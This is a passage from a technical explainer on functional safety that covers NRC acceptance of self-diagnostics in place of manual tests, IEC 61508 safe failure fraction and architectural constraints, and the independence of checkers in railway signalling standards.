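It argued that programs do not degrade, so a functional test of software only has to verify that the code has not changed and is running, which checksums and watchdogs can do continuously. This is sound for wear, because an unchanged program that passed a logic test last quarter should give the same outputs to the same inputs today. But a manual logic test that happened to use an untried combination of inputs might also expose an original programming mistake, which a checksum cannot do. The case for dropping the manual test therefore relies on thorough testing before the system enters service.

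The NRC staff asked for evidence on that point as well as on the diagnostics. *Audit Plan for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Kallan, 2019) describes a planned audit by nine NRC specialists, including experts in human factors and reliability. They wanted to discuss what the self-diagnostics could do and how the developers had controlled their quality, verified them and validated them. The document list included the controller manufacturer's requirements, designs and test records for the diagnostics, a failure analysis of the self-supervision functions, and a reliability analysis of the whole protection system. It also included procedures for the existing manual tests, such as a 92-day operational test, so that reviewers could compare these tests with the diagnostics.

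Neither the request nor the audit plan records what the NRC granted at Vogtle. A later application from the plant, *Evaluation of Proposed Changes*, proposed moving surveillance requirements out of the specifications for actuation logic, so the specifications still contained some requirements at that point. The application does not show how many of the four kinds of test remained.

#### What the NRC staff were prepared to accept

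The staff's reasoning is clearer in a related case. In March 2020, Westinghouse asked the NRC to review a general method for removing manual tests from Common Q systems similar to Vogtle's. Westinghouse's *Comments on Draft Safety Evaluation for WCAP-18461* (2020) reproduces the staff's draft response. In Westinghouse's method, an analyst matches each failure mode of the manually tested components to a self-diagnostic, then judges whether the diagnostics detect and respond to the failures adequately.

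This is the same kind of failure analysis used to calculate diagnostic coverage. Under IEC 61508, a self-check that detects 90% of dangerous failures earns credit for 90%, but the NRC staff required the diagnostics to cover every failure mode that the manual test would have found. Where the analysis showed no coverage for a component, the owner had to keep the manual test or create a new one. This stricter requirement makes sense when the manual test is removed, because no later examination would catch what the diagnostics missed.

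The staff reached a separate view on each kind of test:

| Manual test | NRC staff's draft view |
|---|---|
| Channel check | An automatic, continuous comparison is an acceptable replacement |
| Channel operational test | The owner can drop it if the diagnostics cover all the faults it would find |
| Actuation logic test | The owner can drop it for components with diagnostic coverage and must keep it for the rest |
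| Actuation logic output test | No evaluation, because Westinghouse did not propose removing it |

The last row differs from Vogtle, where Southern Nuclear had asked to remove the output test as well. Westinghouse wrote in the general report that plants converting to Common Q would need a test for that part of the system.

The staff checked that every detected fault triggers an alarm, and the design gives operators a visible and an audible signal in the main control room. Depending on the application, a watchdog can announce the failure, trip its division, or set the outputs to values chosen in advance. If a fault disables one division, the other three can still perform the safety functions. The staff also wanted people to look for faults that the automatic supervision might miss, for example through operator rounds and monthly engineering reports.

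The draft accepted an assumed response time for the digital equipment in place of a regular measurement. The staff reasoned that it normally stays constant unless something fails. Owners still had to measure the response times of the sensors and the devices that act on the plant, and the total still had to fit within the time the accident analysis allows.

The draft did not remove tests from any particular plant. Each owner would have to compare its system with Westinghouse's failure analysis, look for failure modes the analysis omitted, and justify any diagnostics written for that plant. The staff drew no conclusion about those plant-specific diagnostics because Westinghouse had not submitted an actual application to examine.

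Even Southern Nuclear's broader request kept physical tests. Staff would still send an actuation signal to the valves that isolate the reactor's supply of demineralised water every 24 months, during a refuelling shutdown, and verify that each valve moves to the correct position. The company proposed to route that signal through the electronic module that commands the valve, so that the test would also cover the connection between the module and the valve.

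## Safe failure fraction and the limits it sets on a single channel

Fast detection and the right response lower a controller's PFD, but the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also caps the SIL a design may claim, whatever its PFD. Engineers call this cap an architectural constraint. A manufacturer can determine the cap by Route 1H, which uses the safe failure fraction (SFF), or Route 2H, which uses failure records from equipment in service.

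### What the fraction counts

SFF treats detected dangerous failures as if they were safe:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures. Diagnostic coverage (DC) leaves safe failures out, so the two figures can be far apart. If nine in ten of a valve's failures make it close, which is its safe state, its SFF is 90% even if it has no self-checks and its DC is zero. If s is the safe share of all failures, then:

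SFF = s + (1 − s) × DC

Half of the example element's 1,000 failures per billion hours are safe, so 90% coverage gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%.

The result depends on which failures count as safe. Under the first edition, any failure that was not dangerous could count. Suppose a manufacturer adds status lamps that fail 1,000 times per billion hours and have nothing to do with the shutdown valve. Counting those failures as safe would raise the SFF of the controller without self-checks from 50% to 75%. Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out this loophole in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (2006). The 2010 edition narrowed it. According to O'Reilly's summary of the changes, *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, only failures that force the safe state, such as a false trip, now count. The safe failures of the element in the example all cut the current to the valve, so they qualify.

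A self-check that is too slow for its application earns no credit towards SFF either. *Understanding Safe Failure Fraction*, a post by the chip maker Analog Devices, concludes that one chip can have several SFFs, depending on the system around it. A self-check accurate to 2%, for instance, cannot count if the manufacturer claims the function is accurate to 1%. A designer could raise a signal converter's SFF from 85% to above 95% by adding a second converter and comparing their outputs.

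### Simple and complex elements

Route 1H is stricter with equipment that engineers understand less well. It divides elements into Type A and Type B. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give three tests, and an element must pass all of them to be Type A:

- The failure modes of the element and all its parts are well defined.
- Engineers can completely determine how the element behaves when it has a fault.
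- Dependable failure data support the claimed rates of detected and undetected dangerous failures.

Anything else is Type B. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, places most switches and valves in Type A and most controllers in Type B, because nobody can list with certainty every way a processor and its software may fail. A sensor that sends a plain analogue current may be Type A after extensive use, while one that processes its readings and sends them over a network is usually Type B. Even a simple device, such as a new mechanical switch, is Type B if it lacks dependable failure data, because it fails the third test.

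### Hardware fault tolerance

The cap also depends on hardware fault tolerance (HFT), the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can have and still perform its safety function. A single channel has an HFT of 0. If a subsystem has n channels and needs k of them to act, its HFT is n − k. The three-transmitter stage described earlier, in which any two transmitters can trigger a shutdown, has an HFT of 1, and the three-valve stage has an HFT of 2. If a shutdown required a signal from all three transmitters, the HFT would be 0, because one frozen transmitter could block the shutdown.

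### The table and the example element

Route 1H combines SFF, type and HFT into the highest SIL that a subsystem may claim:

| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type A, HFT 1 | Type A, HFT 2 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 | Type B, HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | None | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
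| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Each additional fault that the subsystem can tolerate raises the maximum SIL by one level, up to SIL 4. Because Type B elements are more complex, their limit is one level lower than that of Type A elements in most cells of the table, but the limits are the same once the SFF reaches 99%. A single channel cannot qualify for SIL 4, however good its self-checks are.

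Engineers apply the table separately to the sensors, the controller and the valves, and the lowest result limits the whole function. They also calculate the PFD, and the lower of the two answers counts. For the example element, as a Type B single channel with yearly proof tests and eight-hour repairs, the two answers differ at every level of coverage:

| Diagnostic coverage | SFF | PFD and its SIL band | Highest SIL under Route 1H |
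|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.0022 (SIL 2) | None |
| 60% | 80% | 0.00088 (SIL 3) | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.00022 (SIL 3) | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.000026 (SIL 4) | SIL 3 |

At 90% coverage, the cap keeps the controller below SIL 3 even though its PFD would allow that level. To reach SIL 3, the manufacturer can raise the coverage or add a second controller that can perform the safety function alone, which raises the HFT to 1.

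The steps in the table also affect how much coverage is worth adding. Because half of this element's failures are safe, it needs a DC of only 80% to reach an SFF of 90%, but a DC of 98% to reach an SFF of 99%. Raising coverage from 80% to 97% would cut the undetected rate from 100 to 15 per billion hours without changing the cap.

When the channels of a subsystem differ, engineers first rate each element as if it stood alone. A channel gets the rating of its weakest element, and the subsystem gets the rating of its best channel plus its HFT. Lundteigen works through a case with three channels rated SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2, any one of which can perform the safety function. The HFT is 2, so the subsystem may claim SIL 4, which no single channel could, provided the PFD also meets the SIL 4 target. Without the best channel, the subsystem may claim only SIL 2.

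### Why the cap overrides the calculation

Lundteigen compares the cap to brake pads because it limits how far engineers may rely on a PFD. An underestimated failure rate makes the PFD too low, and the designer then chooses too simple a layout. *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints*, from the certification firm exida, says the cap is meant to stop people from claiming that one set of equipment cuts a risk by seven orders of magnitude.

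The PFD has weaknesses besides leaving out systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand note that analysts may overlook failure modes, and that they usually calculate an average, which hides how the risk grows between proof tests. Such gaps probably widen as equipment becomes more complex, which is a reason to treat Type B elements more strictly.

The example element shows how the cap can help. Suppose its real failure rates are ten times the estimates, an error as large as Hauge and colleagues reported for predictions that assume nearly perfect conditions. At 90% coverage, the PFD would then be 0.0022 instead of 0.00022. That is in the SIL 2 band, and the cap had already limited the element to SIL 2. The SFF would stay at 95% because the error multiplies its numerator and denominator equally.

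The cap protects less well against an inflated coverage figure, because the manufacturer uses the same figure to calculate SFF. Suppose an element has a claimed DC of 99% but a real DC of 90%. The table would allow SIL 3 with the claimed figure but only SIL 2 with the real one. The element's real PFD would be 0.00022, which is still good enough for SIL 3, so the margin between the calculation and the cap is large enough to cover the error. If the assumed failure rates were also ten times too low, the real PFD would be 0.0022 and the SIL 3 claim would be wrong.

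### Route 2H: field records instead of SFF

The 2010 edition added Route 2H for equipment with a long service history. It drops SFF and the distinction between Type A and Type B from the choice of HFT, and sets a minimum HFT for each SIL:

| SIL required | Minimum HFT |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0 |
| SIL 2, rare use | 0 |
| SIL 2, frequent or continuous use | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | 2 |

In return, the failure rates must come from data collected systematically on similar devices in similar conditions. The PFD must also allow for uncertainty in those rates. exida's *What Architectural Constraints Does My Device Meet, and What Does it Mean?* (2016) gives the required confidence in the data as 90%.

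Lundteigen notes that engineers have no agreed standard for how much operating experience is enough, but cites exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that total. The manufacturer depends on customers to record failures properly, and a change to the hardware or software during those years can invalidate the earlier records.

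Suppose the example element has 60% coverage and 30 million hours of records, in which technicians found six dangerous failures that the self-checks had missed. The observed rate is 200 per billion hours, which gives a PFD of 0.00088. But a worse element could have had only six failures by luck. To be 90% confident, the engineer uses the rate at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing six or fewer failures. That rate, about 351 per billion hours, raises the PFD to about 0.0015. The element could then support SIL 2 as a single channel in a rarely used function, whereas Route 1H would limit it to SIL 1.

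Route 2H benefits plant owners when Route 1H would make them buy a second device. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a Type B pressure transmitter with an SFF of 85% can be used alone at SIL 2 under Route 2H, but Route 1H requires a second transmitter. The more cautious failure rates used in Route 2H may still push the PFD too high, in which case the owner has to add the second transmitter or run proof tests more often. exida's *Criteria for the Application of IEC 61508:2010 Route 2H* recommends the route because it does not impose "artificial redundancy". exida has a commercial interest in Route 2H, since it applies the route in its certification work and offers its own failure databases as supporting evidence.

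New electronics rarely qualify for Route 2H because they have no service history. The route also requires a second channel for SIL 3, so a designer cannot use it to reach SIL 3 with a single channel.

### What critics object to

SFF is a ratio, so a manufacturer can improve it without reducing dangerous failures. The 2010 rule on safe failures excludes failures of the status lamps but still counts additional false trips. Without self-checks, the example element has an SFF of 50%. Doubling its safe failures from 500 to 1,000 per billion hours would raise its SFF to 67%, and as a Type B single channel it could then claim SIL 1 instead of nothing. It would still have 500 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, and it would shut the plant down needlessly twice as often.

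An unreliable part with good self-checks can have the same effect. Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a blog post by Tom Meany, who has worked on safety standards, gives the example of working memory. Meany assumes 1,000 soft errors per billion hours for each megabit and says that error-correcting codes can bring the memory's SFF close to 99.9%. If the manufacturer of the example element, which has 90% coverage, adds five megabits of this memory, the element gains 4,995 safe or detected failures per billion hours and 5 undetected dangerous ones. The undetected dangerous rate rises from 50 to 55 per billion hours, but SFF also rises, from 95% to 99.1%, so the highest level the element may claim moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

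Meany considers this bad practice, though it complies with the standard. In his other Analog Devices post, he mentions proposals to add a requirement for "balanced architectures" to the third edition, but doubts whether it will solve the problem.

His main objection concerns two parts with the same rate of undetected dangerous failures:

| | Reliable part | Poor part |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per billion hours | 50 | 5,000 |
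| Diagnostic coverage | None | 99% |
| Undetected dangerous failures per billion hours | 50 | 50 |
| SFF, if neither has safe failures | 0% | 99% |
| Highest SIL as a Type B single channel | None | SIL 3 |

Both rates of undetected failure are low enough for SIL 3 in continuous use. The reliable part fails dangerously about once in 2,300 years and the poor part about once in 23 years, yet only the poor part qualifies for a SIL. To use the reliable part, the designer has to add self-checks or a second channel, which makes the design more complex. Meany asks whether anyone has shown that the benefit outweighs the added risk.

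The poor part is also more sensitive to mistakes, because its undetected failure rate depends on a coverage estimate and the reliable part's does not. If the poor part's coverage turns out to be 95%, that rate rises from 50 to 250 per billion hours. The poor part also needs a correct response each time a self-check finds a fault, which happens about once every 23 years.

When Meany asked his LinkedIn followers which kind of system they would prefer, the 58 votes split evenly. Ten of the voters belonged to the IEC working group responsible for the standard, and seven of those chose the reliable system without self-checks. A poll of one engineer's followers is weak evidence of what the profession thinks, but it shows that members of the working group disagree on the point. Meany had also heard that SFF was a major subject of debate in the committee around 2008, and that Route 2H was one of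 the outcomes.

Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out another weakness in the standards, which did not clearly separate self-checks from proof tests. Some plants use partial stroke testing, which moves a shutdown valve a short way without stopping the flow. The standards left unclear whether such a test counts towards SFF if it runs every week, or if it runs every two months. Suppose half of a Type A valve's failures are dangerous and the test finds 60% of those. Counting the test as a self-check raises SFF from 50% to 80%, and the valve's cap from SIL 1 to SIL 2. Manufacturers also calculate failure rates on different assumptions, which makes SFF a poor basis for comparing products.

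They suggested a possible replacement, the diagnostic failure fraction (DFF):

DFF = λ_DD / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Safe failures appear only in the denominator of DFF, so more false trips lower the score. The example element has a DFF of 45% at 90% coverage. If its safe failures doubled, DFF would fall to 30%, whereas SFF would rise from 95% to 97%. The standard would need new thresholds because DFF has a different scale from SFF. DFF would not solve Meany's problem, because his reliable part would still score 0% and his poor part 99%.

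Lundteigen and Rausand went further in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009). They accepted that a cap may be needed to compensate for systematic failures, but concluded that SFF is unnecessary and should not determine the cap. Signoret and Leroy are harsher in *Reliability Assessment of Safety and Production Systems*. They call SFF "the false good idea" and, in a line Meany quotes, "a practical criterion avoiding to think". Signoret has helped develop IEC and ISO functional safety standards, so this criticism also comes from inside the field.

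### How far uncertain data justify the rule

The usual defence of SFF is that nobody knows failure rates well enough to rely on the PFD alone. A claimed rate of 50 dangerous failures per billion hours is hard to confirm. Even if engineers ran a thousand of Meany's reliable parts for five years without a dangerous failure, they could be 90% confident only that the rate was below about 53. For a new part, they have to predict the rate. Self-checks offer some protection if that prediction is too low, because they catch some of the additional failures too.

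Some voters in Meany's poll also seemed to reason that a system with self-checks would do better in practice once design mistakes were included. This is plausible for some mistakes, since a watchdog will catch a program that hangs whether the cause is a broken part or a programming error. But SFF measures only how well self-checks handle random hardware failures, so a high value is weak evidence that they will catch design mistakes.

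Meany replies that uncertainty affects both of his parts. If the predicted rates are ten times too low, each part has 500 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, and the self-checks have given the poor part no advantage. He would rather address uncertainty directly by requiring a stated level of confidence in the failure data. He also believes the common handbooks for electronic components are conservative on average, though he could not find the comparison with field data that he remembered. Hauge and colleagues reported errors in the opposite direction for safety equipment in plants. Both may be right, because a plant exposes equipment to dirt, vibration and poor maintenance that a component handbook does not cover.

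These arguments support a cap more strongly than they support SFF. A tenfold error in failure rates is realistic, and it is reasonable to guard against one with a limit that forces some designers to add a second channel they don't need. A minimum HFT for each SIL would provide much of that protection without rewarding false trips or unreliable memory. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, took this approach for sensors and valves, whose required HFT did not depend on SFF. However, a minimum HFT alone gives manufacturers no reason to improve self-checks beyond what they need to meet the PFD target.

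Even the critics do not want to rely on the PFD alone. Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether prescriptive rules give false comfort, but still consider architectural constraints useful for preserving good practice. Meany ends his Analog Devices post by conceding that SFF may be a good compromise, since it is hard for a committee to write simple rules that cover every case.

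## When the self-check itself fails

The formulas for diagnostic coverage, SFF and PFD all assume that the self-check works. But a self-check consists of circuits and programs that can fail like any others. When it fails, the safety function often carries on as before until a fault occurs that the self-check should have caught.

### Why the order of failures matters

A controller may have a watchdog that closes a shutdown valve by cutting its current if the processor hangs. If the watchdog fails first, nothing happens, because the processor is still working. If the processor then hangs months later, the current stays on, and nobody knows that the valve will not close when the pressure rises. Analog Devices' *Are Some Diagnostics Self-checking?* gives this sequence as the main reason for new rules in the third edition of IEC 61508.

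Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* describes the problem with a Markov model, a set of states with a rate for each move between them. The three states are "healthy", "check dead" and "function failed undetected". For the example element, with 500 dangerous failures per billion hours and 99% coverage, the moves are:

| From | To | Cause | Rate (per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
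| Healthy | Function failed undetected | A dangerous failure that even a working check would miss | 5 |
| Healthy | Check dead | A silent failure of the check | Depends on the check |
| Check dead | Function failed undetected | Any dangerous failure | 500 |

When a self-check fails, an undetected dangerous failure becomes 1/(1 − DC) times as likely, where DC is the check's diagnostic coverage. That factor is 2.5 at 60% coverage, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so a design that relies more on its self-check loses more when the check fails.

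The overall effect depends on how long the check is likely to stay dead. If it fails silently at a rate λ_C and someone tests it at intervals of T, the average chance that it is dead is about λ_C × T/2. The average rate of undetected dangerous failures is then approximately:

λ_DU + λ_DD × λ_C × T/2

For the example element at 99% coverage, this gives:

| Silent failures of the check (per billion hours) | Undetected dangerous failures if nobody tests the check for 20 years (per billion hours) | The same, if someone tests it every two years |
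|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 27 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 9.3 |

In the last row, the untested check leaves almost as many undetected failures as a perfectly reliable check with 90% coverage, although the manufacturer's analysis would still give its coverage as 99%.

A yearly proof test may not reveal that a self-check has failed. If technicians raise the pressure signal and watch the valve close, they test the safety function, but an element with a failed self-check would still pass. To test the self-check as well, they have to create a fault that it should detect.

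### What the 2010 edition leaves open

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires information about failures of the self-check but sets few limits on those failures. According to Analog Devices, the manufacturer must give the diagnostics' failure modes and failure rate in the safety manual, which tells buyers how to use the product safely. The standard does not make clear what buyers should do with this information, but Analog Devices assumes they could use it to detect a failed diagnostic.

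Under the edition's definitions, a failure of the self-check is not a dangerous failure of the safety function, because the function can still act. It therefore adds nothing to λ_D and does not lower the SFF. Part 2 has no equivalent of SFF for the check. If the designer cannot show that the check is sufficiently separate from the function, the check becomes safety-related too. Analog Devices found only limited guidance for checks that are separate, in the non-binding Part 6.

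Part 1 also gives manufacturers a reason to claim less reliability than they could. A diagnostic with a claimed dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour could automatically become safety-related, so Analog Devices suggests that a manufacturer might limit the claim to 10⁻⁵. That is 10,000 failures per billion hours, 20 times the dangerous failure rate of the example element. If the diagnostic failed that often and nobody tested it, it would not be working for about 53% of a 20-year life on average, and its average coverage would fall from 99% to about 47%. The diagnostic may be much more reliable than claimed, but a buyer who has only the claimed figure cannot assume so.

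### How the car and machinery standards close the gap

The car safety standard ISO 26262 has had a latent-fault metric since 2011, as Analog Devices notes. A latent fault does no harm alone and stays hidden until a second fault makes it harmful. A failed self-check is a typical example. The metric measures how well a design prevents such faults from staying hidden.

In ISO 13849-1, a Category 2 system has a single functional channel and separate test equipment. According to IFA's *Functional safety of machine controls*, which explains the standard's 2015 edition, the test equipment's mean time to dangerous failure must be at least half that of the functional channel. Its dangerous failure rate may therefore be at most twice the channel's. Analog Devices instead says the test equipment's failure rate must be no more than half that of the safety function, which would be four times as strict.

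The condition applies when a designer uses the standard's simplified method. IFA explains that test equipment should not fail before the parts it monitors, but that spending much more on its reliability than on the safety function's would be inefficient. The limit is a fairly generous compromise between these aims. For the example element, it is 1,000 silent failures per billion hours, as shown in the last row of the table above.

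ISO 13849-1 sets less strict requirements for test equipment in Categories 3 and 4, which have two functional channels. In these categories, the safety function would be lost only if the test equipment and both channels all failed dangerously, and IFA calls the chance of this happening unnoticed extremely small.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report with Markov formulas for these architectures, allows any ratio between the two failure rates, so a designer with less reliable test equipment can calculate the resulting loss of safety. ISO calls the loss of the test function a "dangerous failure" of the test channel to avoid inventing another term, although the safety function still works. The formulas don't account for self-checks on the test equipment, so they overstate the danger when it has them.

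The other machinery standard, IEC 62061, treats a diagnostic as a separate function, with its own measures against design mistakes. According to Analog Devices, the 2021 edition offers two options, assuming the equipment is proof-tested every ten years. The diagnostic can have the same systematic capability and hourly rate of dangerous failure as the safety function, or it can be tested every two years. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2026) strengthened the requirements for regular testing.

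Testing a self-check can make up for much of its unreliability. Suppose the example element's check fails silently 500 times per billion hours. If nobody tests the check for ten years, the element has about 16 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. Testing it every two years cuts this to about 7.

### The third edition's rules for diagnostics

The third edition of IEC 61508 adds a clause on diagnostic functions, 7.4.12, to Part 2. Analog Devices' *Are Your Diagnostics Really Part of the Safety Function?*, written as the final draft was about to go to a vote in mid-2026, describes two requirements. The self-check's systematic capability may be at most one level below that of the safety function, so a function with a capability of 3 needs a self-check with a capability of at least 2. In some cases, the self-check also needs a minimum diagnostic safe failure fraction (DSFF).

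In an article on an earlier draft, Analog Devices gives the formula:

DSFF = safe failure rate of the check / total failure rate of the check

A safe failure of the check is one that sends the equipment to its safe state, usually through a false alarm. The draft's thresholds are 60% and 90%. A single-channel SIL 3 design needs a DSFF of 90% as well as an SFF of 99%. If a check has 1,000 failures per billion hours, a DSFF of 90% leaves 100 of them silent. In the earlier table, that lowers the rate of undetected dangerous failures over 20 years from 48 to 9.3 per billion hours.

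DSFF has the same weakness as SFF because it is also a ratio. Suppose one check has 100 failures per billion hours, all silent, and another has 10,000, of which 1,000 are silent and 9,000 cause false shutdowns. The first scores 0% and the second 90%, yet the second fails silently ten times as often and shuts the plant down needlessly about once every 13 years. ISO 13849's condition is more sensible here because it limits the failure rate itself. For the example element, the first check would be well within the limit and the second would only just meet it.

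The requirement for systematic capability covers design errors, which DSFF cannot measure. For instance, a watchdog that is reset in the wrong routine won't detect a hung program. Every unit sold has this flaw from the first day, even if no part ever breaks. In the three-state model, each unit starts in the state where the check has failed, at least for hung programs.

Analog Devices' *Designing a Functionally Safe SIL 3 Analog Output Module* (2023) reports that the new edition is also planned to warn against using a chip's built-in diagnostics to detect failures of the same chip, unless its maker developed the chip to IEC 61508. Analog Devices has a commercial interest in this rule, since the article promotes one of the company's certified chips.

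Certifiers already raise these questions. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a practitioner's account of the coming edition, describes frequent discussions about "diagnostics of diagnostics" during independent assessments and expresses hope that the clearer rules will end them. The rules may still not settle which monitors count as diagnostics.

Analog Devices gives the example of a monitor on a 3.3-volt power supply. The monitor holds the equipment in its safe state if the voltage is too high or too low. The voltage becomes too high only when something has failed, so the high-voltage half of the monitor is a diagnostic. But the voltage is too low every time the equipment starts, while it rises from zero to about 3 volts. The safety function depends on the monitor during this normal start, so the low-voltage half is part of the safety function.

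Because of this distinction, the manufacturer has to show that the low-voltage half has the same systematic capability as the rest of the function. Its undetected dangerous failures count directly towards the PFD, and it needs its own self-checks, which may also need to meet the DSFF requirement. Analog Devices suggests pulling the monitor's input low at regular intervals to check that the monitor responds. With two monitors, testing once a year might be enough for SIL 2 and once a month for SIL 3.

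### How many layers of checking are worthwhile

A check on the check can also fail, so a designer could keep adding layers forever, but the benefit of each new layer shrinks quickly. Suppose the example element's check fails silently 500 times per billion hours, and a second check, which itself never fails, catches 90% of those failures. Over a 20-year period, adding the second check reduces the element's undetected dangerous failures from 27 to about 7.2 per billion hours.

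If the second check also fails silently 500 times per billion hours and nobody ever tests it, the figure rises only to about 7.7. The additional danger arises only when the second check, the first check and the function fail in that order. A third layer would therefore improve little, provided the failures are unrelated.

### A check that reveals its own failure and one that does not

Some self-checks need no second layer of checking because their own failures show up quickly. Analog Devices gives the example of a 16-bit checksum on a data bus. The sender transmits a checksum with each message, and the receiver recalculates it and sends the equipment to its safe state if the two values differ.

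If the receiver's calculating circuit breaks and produces arbitrary values, each has a one in 65,536 chance of matching the sender's, so the next message almost certainly triggers a shutdown. If a single bit of the result sticks at 0, about half of all messages will still pass. But the chance that 20 varied messages in a row will pass is about one in a million, and a bus may carry that many in a fraction of a second.

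The circuit that compares the values is the weak point. If its output sticks at "match", the receiver accepts every message, including corrupted ones. Analog Devices assumes that the calculating circuit is ten times as large as the comparing circuit and calculates a DSFF of over 99% in a simplified analysis. If failures are proportional to size, the DSFF is 10/11, or 91%, even when every failure of the comparing circuit is silent. That still meets the SIL 3 threshold without any additional test.

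The argument works less well when the data rarely changes. A checksum on program memory should give the same result every time, so a calculating circuit that froze on its last correct result could keep passing. The designer can prevent this by clearing the old result before each calculation. Analog Devices describes a similar problem in which one converter sets an output current and a second measures it. If the current stays the same for a year, the second converter can freeze at the right reading unnoticed. The equipment can expose the fault by periodically switching the second converter's input to a different, known voltage.

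A watchdog is harder to check because a working one normally stays silent, as does one that can no longer act. Analog Devices points out that the system relies on the assumption that the watchdog would have acted if the processor had not reset it. If half of the watchdog's failures trigger it needlessly and the other half disable it, its DSFF is 50%, below the lower threshold.

The direct way to test a watchdog is to withhold its reset and see whether the watchdog cuts the current. In the example controller, this closes the shutdown valve, so the owner would want to run the test only when the plant is stopped or starting up. If the plant runs for two years without a break, a watchdog failure just after the start-up test can go undetected for almost all of that time.

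## Independence between a checker and what it checks

A self-check can work correctly until a fault occurs and still miss that fault, because the fault also disables the check. For example, a watchdog that shares the processor's clock stops when the clock stops, so it can't detect the failure. Testing the watchdog more often would not help, because it works until the clock fails. The remedy is for the function and its check to share nothing that a single fault could disable.

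### What has to be separate

For the controller that holds a shutdown valve open by supplying current, the main things to separate are:

| What the function and the check share | How one fault defeats both | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A processor that hangs also stops running the check | Run the check on other hardware |
| Memory | The main program overwrites the check's limits or results by mistake | Give the check memory that the main program cannot change |
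| Clock | The watchdog slows down with the processor | Give the watchdog its own clock |
| Power supply | A low voltage corrupts both calculations | Use separate supplies, or a monitor that forces the safe state |
| Inputs | A sensor that reads low gives both the same wrong pressure | Give the check its own sensor |
| Design | Both contain the same wrong formula | Have another team develop the check, preferably on a different principle |
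| Means of shutdown | The check finds a fault, but the switch that should cut the current has failed closed | Give the check its own switch in the same circuit |

Some checks need less independence than others. A working processor can test its own memory, so that test may earn credit for memory faults. But nobody can rely on a processor to report that it has hung.

*Rationale*, a design guide from the chip maker Microchip, gives an example of a checker with its own means of shutdown. An electronic fuse must disconnect a load within 10 milliseconds of a short circuit. Its main circuit has to act within 2 microseconds, or the current will destroy it. If that happens, a supervisory circuit disconnects the load within 2 milliseconds by another route, such as a pyrofuse, which breaks the connection with a small explosive charge. The supervisory circuit can be a thousand times slower than the main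 one and still meet the 10-millisecond limit because it does not rely on the part that burned out.

Engineers disagree about whether a check may sit on the same chip as the function it checks. eeNews Europe's *Functional safety for integrated circuits* argues that when both fail together, the cause is often electrical interference, the power supply or overheating, which would probably have affected a separate chip too. The standard does not require a separate chip, but some assessors insist on one for watchdogs and power supply monitors because these are the last line of defence. Their caution is reasonable, since a second chip protects against a crack or short circuit inside the first, even though it does little against a hot cabinet.

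### The railway rule

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, deals with independence in detail. The 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body published as NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), requires SIL 3 and SIL 4 systems to stay safe after any single hazardous hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. Designers can achieve this in three ways:

- **Composite fail-safety:** at least two independent items perform the function, and the system may do something less restrictive, such as turning a signal green, only if enough of them agree.
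- **Reactive fail-safety:** one item performs the function, while a checker rapidly detects any hazardous fault and forces the safe state.
- **Inherent fail-safety:** one item performs the function, and every credible way it can fail is harmless.

Reactive fail-safety is closest to the self-checks in IEC 61508. The check may use coded data, repeated calculations whose results are compared, or continual tests. In each case, the checker counts as a second item, and the standard requires it to be independent of the first.

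The system must detect a fault and shut down within the time a hazardous condition is allowed to last. For example, if the output drives a signalling relay that needs more than 100 milliseconds to respond, the system could have up to 100 milliseconds, because a shorter wrong output would not move the relay. The checker must also keep its integrity throughout the system's life, and any loss of integrity must lead to the safe state. This is stricter than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which allows a check to fail silently. Once the system is in its safe state, only a controlled repair procedure may release it, even if further faults occur.

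Composite systems have much more time, because a fault in one item does no harm until another item fails too. NEN gives a formula for the longest interval T between tests:

T < target rate / (failure rate of A × failure rate of B)

Suppose each of two items has 500 hazardous failures per billion hours, and the target for the whole function is one hazardous failure per billion hours. The interval may then be up to 10⁻⁹ / (5 × 10⁻⁷)², or 4,000 hours (more than five months). The standard also includes an alternative formula from German signalling rules, which halves this to 2,000 hours.

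Both results hold only if the two items fail independently. If one failure in a hundred disabled both items at once, such failures alone would occur five times per billion hours, which is five times the target. Testing would not reduce that rate.

Requiring agreement also makes the system less reliable. In Microchip's example, two identical units must agree before the system acts. If each unit fails 200 times per billion hours, the pair fails almost 400 times. With a well-designed comparison, most of these failures stop trains instead of endangering them.

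#### How one item can affect another

The railway standard sorts the ways in which independence can fail into four groups, shown here with typical examples:

| | From one item to the other | From outside to both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A short circuit or electrical cross-talk | A voltage surge, heat or vibration |
| Through information | Wrong data from one item misleads the other | The same wrong signal reaches both |

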